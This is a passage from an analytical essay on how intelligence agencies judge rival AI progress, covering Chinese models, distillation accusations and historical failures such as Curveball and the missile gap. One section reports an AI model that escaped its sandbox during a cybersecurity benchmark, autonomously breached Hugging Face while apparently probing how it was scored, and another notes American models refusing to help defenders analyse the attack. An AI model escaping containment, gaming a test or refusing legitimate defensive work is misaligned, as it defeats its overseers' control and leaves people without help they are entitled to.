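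In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party disputed DeepSeek's account. According to HS Today's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee said DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that are subject to US restrictions on export to China. PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reports that the committee demanded an explanation from Nvidia. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's rules to the letter, and that its large reported revenue from Singapore came from customers who were billed there but had the products sent elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan.

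The two sides were partly talking about different things. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would take about eight weeks to supply 2.79 million chip-hours. A company could own tens of thousands of chips and still use only 2,048 of them for one run. The committee's claim, if true, would show that DeepSeek had more resources than its admirers thought, but not that its stated cost for the final run was false.

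The committee also judged that America's lead was probably about three months, not the often-cited 18. More than a year later, The Cipher Brief reported assessments that open Chinese models trailed the best American ones by three to six months, while Epoch AI estimated closer to seven. These estimates use different methods, but they give no sign that R1 began a rapid Chinese advance past the United States.

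The agencies therefore failed to anticipate an important model even though DeepSeek had been publishing its work, and investors overreacted by treating R1 as a revolution in cost when it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. R1 gave China no decisive advantage, so neither mistake was a false negative in the sense of a missed breakthrough. But if DeepSeek had been close to a breakthrough, the same agencies would probably have missed it. Even after the release, they had trouble finding out how the Chinese state was using the model. In the Hindustan Times article, from July 2025, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says that a "huge gap" remains in what Americans know about its military and intelligence uses.

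### How long Kimi K3 stayed near the top

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, surprised Silicon Valley again when it released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 soon ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. By 15 September K3 was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

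K3 fell in the ranking over those two months because American companies released models that they must already have been developing in July, when the ranking made the gap look smallest. An agency that compared K3 with its own country's unreleased models would have had less reason for alarm from the start. K3 ranked ninth among models, but if the eight ahead of it all came from the four companies that ABC News names, Moonshot was still fifth among companies.

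ABC News also mentions four other notable Chinese releases between April and August 2026: a preview of DeepSeek's V4, two models from Z.ai and one from Alibaba. An agency that raised an alarm for every impressive Chinese model would have raised about one a month, and officials would soon have stopped listening.

Moonshot also let others download K3. A state can hardly keep a decisive advantage from a model its rivals can also use, so a released model is seldom the breakthrough itself. It is more useful as evidence of how good the company's next, unreleased model might be. To forecast that, an analyst has to know how the company achieved its results.

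### Learning from another company's model

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model thousands or millions of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the developer can also extract the strong model's reasoning, its model can learn the steps as well as the answers. The developer gains abilities that took someone else years of research to develop, and its model may score nearly as well as the strong one on the tasks the questions covered.

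These scores can lead an analyst to credit the developer with discoveries it never made. The analyst may also overestimate the developer's efficiency, because its training costs leave out what the other company spent. A forecast based on past scores may be too high if the developer would progress more slowly without access to the stronger model.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on a large scale since late 2024. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Defense One (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had accused three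 of the companies of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies allegedly sent requests through resellers that hid the requests' origin, switched routes when a provider blocked one, and asked models to narrate the reasoning behind answers they had already given. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and noted that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of distilled data. They were more cautious about the state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not establish that the government directed them.

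CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory names a dozen American models as sources of data for DeepSeek's R1 and a second DeepSeek model. One of those American models, Grok 4, came out in July 2025, after the original R1, so it can't have been used to train that version. The list must combine different models or later versions.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party similarly concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They also warned that China was no longer safely six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Their example is a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). An American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well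 as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That lag is close to six months, and the greater change is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards.

China rejects the accusations. When American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) cited the very short interval between Chinese and American releases. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Fable 5, which had been public for only a few weeks when K3 appeared and could have influenced only the last part of K3's training. It is weaker against the advisory, which CyberScoop says lists 18 American models as sources for Moonshot's K2 and K3.

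The ministry answered the advisory the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), it called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. It threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. American companies do build on Chinese work. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's. That is different from using fraudulent accounts to extract a competitor's outputs, but it shows that Moonshot's models were valuable to an American developer.

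American officials disagree about how far distillation can take a rival. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the three agencies believe distillation has narrowed the performance gap. On the day of the agencies' advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than Kratsios, saying that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

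A company that trains its model on the outputs of several others, a practice called distillation, could surpass them by combining their strengths and adding its own research. Distillation is a reason to lower an estimate of how quickly a rival could advance alone. It is not a reason to lower an estimate of what the rival's current model can do, because a model that can break into a power company is just as dangerous if it learned the skill from Claude.

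An agency could partly separate copying from discovery by giving the rival's model new problems that no foreign model can solve. If it solved them, distillation would be a poor explanation for its abilities. If it failed wherever the suspected source models failed, that would be evidence that its developer was following other labs, though capability tests have limits.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

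All these comparisons use released models, and a state would have good reason not to release its best one. Carlos Perez, a security expert at TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China runs models that are not public. He concluded that the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and both release each model as soon as they finish it. The gap between their public releases is then also six months. If Chinese companies start holding their models back for four months, the public gap grows to ten months, although nothing has changed in the laboratories. If American companies then do the same, the public gap returns to six. An analyst who doesn't know how long each side waits could mistake a change in release policy for a change in progress.

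Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House committees, and could do so soon. Chinese models might then seem to stop improving just as the government began to value them more highly. The restriction would also be weak evidence of a breakthrough, since its purpose could be to protect technology or to pressure foreign customers. A state might also deliberately understate its progress, making the public record even less reliable.

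### The attack on Hugging Face

A cyberattack that known tools could not carry out might reveal a secret model, much as radioactive dust revealed the Soviet bomb. In July 2026, something close to such an attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system ran from beginning to end. The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's software, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Its agents worked from many short-lived computing environments, and its control system moved itself between public services. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. The company informed law enforcement but did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

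An intelligence analyst reading this on 16 July could reasonably have argued that a hostile state was responsible, because the attack was patient, fast and technically new, and its target held valuable AI data. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, and reported that Hugging Face had still not publicly attributed the attack.

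The attack came from the software of an American company, OpenAI, which determined on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), released a week later, states that an OpenAI model had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during a cybersecurity benchmark. No human had directed the attack. METR later judged that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

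A government that had blamed China on 16 July and retaliated within three days would have attacked the wrong country for an American accident. Waiting helped in this case because OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and disclosed what it found. A company in a rival state might keep such an accident secret. Investigators would then be left with an attack that came from the rival's territory but that its government had not ordered.

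The AI model used in an attack doesn't identify the attacker either. American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from a hacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own computers. Someone who knew only that a Chinese model had processed the attacker's commands and the stolen credentials might have thought the attacker was using it. The House committees describe a case in which the attacker did use a Chinese model, from DeepSeek, along with a Chinese hacking tool to breach South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. The tool was open-source, so its origin is weak evidence of who used it.

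States carry out many cyberattacks, and investigators can sometimes identify who was responsible. On 26 August the NSA (2026) joined other American agencies in attributing attacks on military and critical infrastructure networks to QTFY, a Chinese-linked group that has existed since 2018. Investigators can compare a new attack with a known group's earlier ones, but the first attack by a new AI system would have no earlier attacks to match. The attack that most worried an agency would therefore be one of the hardest to attribute.

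## Reading defectors, spies and intercepted messages

Satellite images and released models don't show what a rival's unreleased AI system can do, or what the rival's leaders intend to do with it. To learn that, an agency needs someone who works on the project, or messages between people who do. In the 1990s and early 2000s, American spies got inside the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which was supplying Libya's nuclear programme. The Robb-Silberman commission, appointed by President George W. Bush to investigate American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, called the results invaluable in its *List of Findings and Recommendations* (2005). The commission also investigated how an Iraqi who had made up a weapons programme helped lead the United States into a war.

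### Five checks on a source

An agency can check a human source by asking these questions in order:

- **Access:** Could this person have seen or heard what they report?
- **Motive:** What do they gain if the agency believes them?
- **Track record:** Were their earlier reports right?
- **Internal consistency:** Do the details fit together, and do they fit facts that the agency can check?
- **Traceable origin:** Can the agency follow the report back, through every translator and go-between, to the person who made the observation?

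A source's access to the information matters most, because even an honest person with a perfect record can't report a test result they never saw. A motive to lie is less decisive, since most defectors want something and many still tell the truth.

The same questions apply to an intercepted message. The speaker doesn't know a spy is listening, but may still be guessing, repeating gossip or trying to impress the boss.

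### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi codenamed Curveball, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007). He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. The Germans shared his account with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent other American agencies almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

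The commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, gives enough detail to apply each check to him. He claimed to have worked on the mobile factories and to have been present when an accident at one of them killed 12 people in 1998. The Germans would not let American officers question him. One American met him in May 2000 to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, but the results were inconclusive. After the war, investigators learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the programme began. Travel records showed that he was not in Iraq at the time of the accident.

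His motive should also have worried the agencies. A CIA officer noted in December 2002 that the defector had been more helpful when he needed assistance with resettlement. The CIA later guessed that he had lied to get asylum. In 2011 he publicly admitted lying and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

He had no track record, and the people who dealt with him trusted him less as time went on. In early 2001 the Germans described him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it still thought much of his account was true.

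Curveball's story also conflicted with satellite images, which showed a wall across the route that the mobile factories supposedly took. Two foreign services pointed this out in 2001. American analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew all his reports.

The Americans could not trace his reports to their origin either. According to Prados, the source spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans wrote down his words in German, and the DIA translated them into English. The DIA considered itself only a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether to believe him. But the commission points out that analysts can judge only whether a story is plausible and consistent, and somebody else has to find out whether the source is who he says he is.

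Analysts trusted Curveball largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound. American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. This showed that a country could build the factory he described, but not that Iraq had built one. A spy who described a new way to train AI could cause the same mistake. Researchers might confirm that the method works even if the spy had only read about it.

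Some CIA officers tried to stop their colleagues from relying on Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European division, said that a German official had warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. George Tenet, the CIA's director, wrote that the German later denied this and said he had warned only that nobody could verify this single source. Even the milder warning should have kept Curveball's claims out of a public case for war.

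Colin Powell, the secretary of state, nevertheless presented the mobile factories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He later said that Tenet and his deputies had assured him the intelligence was "solid", according to the Los Angeles Times article *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The speech shocked the German officer who supervised the case, because his service had always told the Americans that the claim was unproven.

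### How one source became several

In October 2002 the American agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, which attributed its claim about the mobile factories to multiple sources. Three other people had reported the factories, but the commission found that each had supplied a single report. One withdrew his claim after the war. The DIA had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, so analysts started using it again two months later, and it ended up in Powell's speech.

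Readers could also mistake repetition for confirmation. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning, repeatedly covered the same subjects. The commission found that this made the evidence seem to be growing even when every article relied on the same source.

Doubts disappeared as one assessment became the basis for the next. *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reports that Senator Pat Roberts, whose committee investigated the pre-war estimate on Iraq, called this a "layering effect". Suppose a conclusion depends on three judgements in a row, each 80% likely to be right if the one before it is. The conclusion is then only about 51% likely, but someone who reads only the last judgement may think it is 80%. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) describes the committee's finding that the estimate's main judgements were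 overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports.

Britain had similar problems with its human sources on Iraq. A committee chaired by Lord Butler reported in July 2004 that later checks had cast doubt on a high proportion of them. It partly blamed MI6, the foreign intelligence service, for not applying its own validation procedures well enough. Some reports had also passed through long chains of people. The government's claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order was based on one of the doubtful reports.

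### The aluminium tubes

Intercepted orders and shipments can show what a state is buying, but not why. In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium for bombs. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for rockets.

The commission found that the tubes had the same dimensions as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's specialists had told the CIA that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets, but their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi model. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

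Analysts also thought that Iraq was asking for more precision than a rocket needed. Investigators who went to Iraq after the war found that the official in charge of the factories was demanding and impatient, and that some engineers had tightened the specifications to look effective or avoid blame. An agency reading a rival laboratory's messages could easily misinterpret similar office politics.

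When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story". Iraq would have said so whether it was building rockets or centrifuges, so its statement was no evidence for either, but analysts treated it as further evidence for centrifuges.

The Department of Energy rejected the CIA's explanation of the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its analysts later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed any agency's judgement. Still, officials counting the agencies that support an alarm should ask whether each reached its view independently.

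### Hussein Kamel and Saddam's ambiguity

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and Iraq's best-placed defector, had run the country's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. He told UN inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. He had far better access than Curveball, and investigators concluded after the 2003 war that his claim was true.

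At the time, nobody could verify the defector's claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, because Iraq had kept no proper records of the destruction. His defection also prompted Iraq to release a large cache of documents about its earlier programmes, which made inspectors more suspicious that it was still hiding things. American officials later cited him as proof that Iraq had deceived the inspectors, but gave much less attention to his claim about the destruction. They had good reason not to rely on him entirely, since his evidence was seven years old by 2002 and Iraq could have restarted its programmes.

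Saddam wanted relief from UN sanctions, so he had given up the weapons, but he also wanted Iran to fear that he still had them. According to the commission, only a handful of people knew about his decision to destroy them. An honest Iraqi general could therefore have told the CIA that the weapons existed. An agency that recruits a source close to a rival's AI project should ask whether the source's own leaders might have misled them.

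Before the Gulf War, Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than American analysts thought. That mistake helped to cause the later false alarm, because analysts were determined not to be fooled again and effectively required proof that Iraq had no weapons. They had once judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, but now they said with "high confidence" that it did. The commission thought that suspecting Iraq was reasonable, but that analysts should have told officials how little evidence they had.

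The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no weapons stockpiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, Roberts, a Republican who still supported the war, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorized it if the intelligence had been accurate.

### Pasechnik and the Soviet biological weapons

A defector with no track record can also be telling the truth. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a biological institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He revealed that Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian Soviet organization, was developing biological weapons on an enormous scale, including plague bacteria that resisted antibiotics. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention that bans such weapons.

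Western agencies had suspected a Soviet programme for years. In 1979 more than 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some prominent American scientists found this plausible. Many officials also thought that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little use for germ weapons. So some American officials were sceptical of Pasechnik's account at first.

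Like Curveball, Pasechnik wanted asylum, so his motive was little help in judging whether he was honest. His access was better evidence, because he really had run an institute in the programme. British specialists could also question him directly and at length.

The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 their experts visited several Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything but could not explain some of the equipment. Ken Alibek, the organization's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a more senior insider's account of the programme. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged its existence the same year.

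Alibek knew about Pasechnik's defection, so their accounts were not completely independent. But Alibek had seen the programme himself, so if Pasechnik had lied, that alone would not have made Alibek wrong. Scientists have disputed some of Alibek's later claims, such as those about combining viruses, but he could be wrong about those details and still be right that the programme existed.

More than two years passed between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's admission. During that time, the two governments could ask questions and demand visits without being certain that Pasechnik was telling the truth, because these steps would have done little harm if he had been lying.

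### Operation RYaN

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began Operation RYaN, a search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The name came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Officers in Western capitals had to watch for lights burning late in government buildings, unusual numbers of parked cars, mass slaughter of cattle and blood drives. Moscow told its London office to monitor the price paid to blood donors, apparently unaware that British donors were not paid. By the mid-1980s the list had grown to about 300 indicators, so some were bound to look alarming at any given time.

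Much of what is known about the operation comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them and their careers depended on pleasing it. Headquarters took the reports as evidence that its fears were justified and demanded more.

The officers may have described the lit windows accurately, but headquarters never learned that they thought the windows meant nothing. An agency can reduce this problem by asking officers what they think as well as what they have seen, and by not punishing them for having nothing to report. The *List of Findings and Recommendations* notes a related problem in American agencies, where rewarding case officers for the number of sources they recruited made it harder to recruit good ones.

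In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations were already terrible. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Gordievsky said KGB headquarters also sent its offices a mistaken report that American bases were on alert.

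Historians disagree about how close this came to war. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not really expected an attack. A presidential advisory board that reviewed the evidence in 1990 thought the danger had been serious and said the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Sceptics reply that no known record shows top Soviet leaders panicking over Able Archer, and that several senior Soviet officers later did not remember it.

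Gordievsky was well placed to know what Moscow asked its officers in London to report, but he was not present at the Soviet leadership's meetings. His evidence therefore gives stronger support to the claim that RYaN produced misleading reports than to the claim that these reports nearly caused a war.

Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, was a much better source for Moscow's allies than lit windows. He could see the alliance's internal documents, which would probably have shown real preparations for an attack. He later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing one.

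### Sources inside an AI laboratory

A source in an AI laboratory may have excellent access and still be wrong. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He had talked to the system at length and had no obvious reason to lie, but Google and most outside experts rejected his conclusion. If he had worked in a secret foreign laboratory and told a spy what he believed, the spy would have had a sincere, first-hand report.

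Most employees see only part of a project. An engineer who keeps the chips running may know that a training run is enormous without seeing its results. A researcher may see a surprisingly high test score without knowing that a colleague has found a flaw in the test. A secret project would probably divide its work even more strictly, as the Manhattan Project did.

News reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q* and said that some of the company's researchers had sent its board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Another account denied that the board had received such a letter. Q* reportedly developed into the work behind o1, the OpenAI model that DeepSeek's R1 soon matched. The researchers had found something important, but a foreign government that treated the reported letter as proof of a decisive breakthrough would have been wrong.

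Messages inside a company are also full of ambition and marketing. A laboratory director who writes to a minister may be asking for money, and a manager who tells staff they are weeks from AGI may be trying to stop them from leaving. Suppose a director claims a breakthrough in 90% of months with a real one and in 25% of months without. If the base rate is 1%, a claim raises the probability of a real breakthrough to only about 3.5%.

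An analyst can learn more from messages whose senders have little reason to exaggerate, such as an argument about why a training run failed. It also helps to ask a source for specific facts instead of a verdict like "the system is superhuman," which is almost impossible to check. Other experts can examine details such as which test the system took, under what conditions, how often it failed and who saw the results.

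### Whistleblowers and interviews

Researchers who study how states could verify an AI agreement disagree about how useful insiders would be. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say it is unclear how effective either would be, though they like that neither needs complicated new technology. They argue that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, while interviews depend on how well they can lie.

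The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about the secret project. Suppose that each of them has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one will talk that year is about 92% with 500 people and 22% with 50. Both figures will be lower if the state picks loyal people or threatens their families. Scher expects AI systems to do much more of the research in future, which would let a state keep the secret among fewer people.

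Scher suggests offering whistleblowers money, and asylum for them and their families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But the rewards that attract honest insiders also attract fabricators like Curveball. The commission can reduce this problem by paying only after a case succeeds. An intelligence agency could also delay payment until it has confirmed a report, but it can't always delay asylum, because a genuine source may be in immediate danger.

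Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Scher proposes that a researcher's home country might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. That could protect the researcher from the inspectors, but would make it harder for the researcher to speak against the government. UN inspectors had this problem in Iraq shortly before the war, when many scientists refused to talk unless an Iraqi official was present or the interview was recorded.

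Lie detectors do not solve the problem. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation. A failed test would still be a poor reason to raise an alarm, because a frightened researcher may fail while telling the truth.

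An agency that has no agreement with the rival can still offer asylum and recruit spies, but it can't choose whom to interview.

### Forged messages and voices

Forged documents misled the United States about Iraq without any help from AI. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome what appeared to be the documents for the deal. The commission found that the CIA took months to examine them, even though the State Department's intelligence bureau had quickly voiced doubts.

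The International Atomic Energy Agency recognized the forgery as soon as it reviewed the papers. They contained misspellings, wrong job titles and a reference to an outdated law. One described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday. The CIA then concluded that the earlier reports came from the same forged documents, so the journalist's papers did not independently confirm them. The Butler committee still judged Britain's claim that Iraq had sought African uranium to be well founded, because Britain had other intelligence. Post-war investigators found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991.

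A forger with a modern language model could easily avoid most of these mistakes and imitate the way a particular engineer writes. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate both the voice and the writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to at least three foreign ministers. A polished message or a familiar voice is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, and a real recording is easier to dismiss as fake.

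An agency now has to rely more on where a file came from and who has handled it. A message that its own officers copied from a laboratory's server deserves more trust than the same text from a stranger, although the rival might have planted it there. The agency can also wait for the source to predict something that others can observe. If an intercepted message says a laboratory will move 20,000 chips to a new site next week, satellite images may show whether lorries arrive. A correct prediction would show that the source knows about the chips, but the agency would still need evidence of what the system running on them can do.

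## Testing the evidence for concealment and bluff

A rival government that controls its AI project also controls much of what outsiders see of it. It may conceal a real capability or project, or it may bluff by making others believe in a capability that does not exist or is weaker than claimed. Concealment tends to cause false negatives and bluff false positives, so an agency has to work out which one its rival has reason to attempt.

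### Why states hide or exaggerate

A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress. Arnold makes this point about MAIM in his AI Frontiers commentary, suggesting that China might spread false information to convince the United States that it is less advanced than it is. He considers this rational because it would protect the project from attack and help China win the race, but he thinks it would also make deterrence less stable, especially if the United States noticed the deception.

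A state that wants deterrence, investment or prestige has reason to exaggerate its AI progress. A government and its companies may also disagree about what to disclose, since a laboratory director needs to tell investors that a breakthrough is close, while security officials would prefer to keep that from other countries.

Some states want to look weak to one audience and strong to another, as Saddam Hussein did with the UN and Iran. With AI, a state might demonstrate a cyberweapon to deter attacks while hiding the data centre where it is training the weapon's successor.

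The same boast can therefore mean different things. Here are some invented figures for how often a state's leading laboratory would publicly claim a breakthrough:

| What the state wants | Claims if the breakthrough is real | Claims if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid sabotage | 5% | 20% | 0.25 |
| To deter or impress | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

If a state wants to avoid sabotage, its officials silence the laboratory when it is close to a breakthrough and otherwise let it market its work, so a boast is evidence against a breakthrough. If the state wants to impress, a boast is weak evidence for one. An analyst who thinks the two motives equally likely gets a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which barely changes the odds of a breakthrough. Adopting MAIM would also change how a boast should be interpreted, because states would have more reason to fear sabotage.

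A third party may also want to provoke an alarm. Exiles may hope that a foreign power will overthrow their government, a smaller state may gain if two larger ones damage each other, and a company may want subsidies to catch up with a foreign competitor that is supposedly ahead. Before the Iraq war, the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam removed, introduced American intelligence to the fabricator whose report on mobile factories appeared in Powell's speech.

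### The bomber gap

According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the Soviet Union flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand six times at a Moscow air show in July 1955, and Americans estimated Soviet production rates as if they had seen 60 different aircraft. Other accounts give smaller numbers but agree that the observers counted some aircraft more than once. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) recounts that American estimators forecast that year that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960.

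Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, led a subcommittee that examined American air power. Its hearings opened on 16 April 1956, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings* (1957). After three months of testimony, the subcommittee concluded that the Soviet Union had more bombers comparable to the American B-52 than the United States did.

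American U-2 spy planes had started to photograph Soviet territory by then. The Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of its new Bison bombers. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* describes how photographs from eight flights between 20 June and 10 July 1956 disproved this. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* adds that the photographs covered nine bomber bases and showed no Bisons.

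In another popular account, which conflicts with this one, a U-2 photographed 30 Bisons at a single airfield near Leningrad on 9 July, and analysts multiplied that count by the number of Soviet bomber bases. If that is true, the photographs at first made the false alarm worse. The CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities*, a collection of the original estimates, dates the bomber gap to 1955–1958, so either way the dispute outlasted the first flights.

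The American habit of overestimating Soviet air power predated the air show, and Verrier's *Overestimating Soviet Airpower* traces it to the early 1940s. The Strategy Bridge attributes the bomber forecasts to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do what one's own side would do. The United States was building a large fleet of intercontinental bombers, so its analysts expected the Soviet Union to build one too, although the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing. The Soviet Union put its main effort into missiles instead.

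### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real. Khrushchev then claimed much more, saying on 5 February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, reports that a CIA paper accepted this claim as fact in June 1959.

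The number of missile tests suggested a slower programme. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but by August 1959 the Soviet Union had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the pace was "deliberate", and the intelligence agencies gave up their earlier belief in a crash programme. They still forecast far more launchers than the Soviet Union went on to build:

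| Estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | About 50 | 200 |
| August 1960, CIA | Between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | About 200 | 700 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "A few" | 100–200 |
| June 1961, most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
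| June 1961, Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | **91** |

In February 1960, Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, reported that nobody had identified a Soviet launch site for these missiles. By April, a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only one, the test range.

CIA analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. From their answers, Inlow calculated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. So large an effort seemed unlikely to leave so few signs. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. The U-2 had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960.

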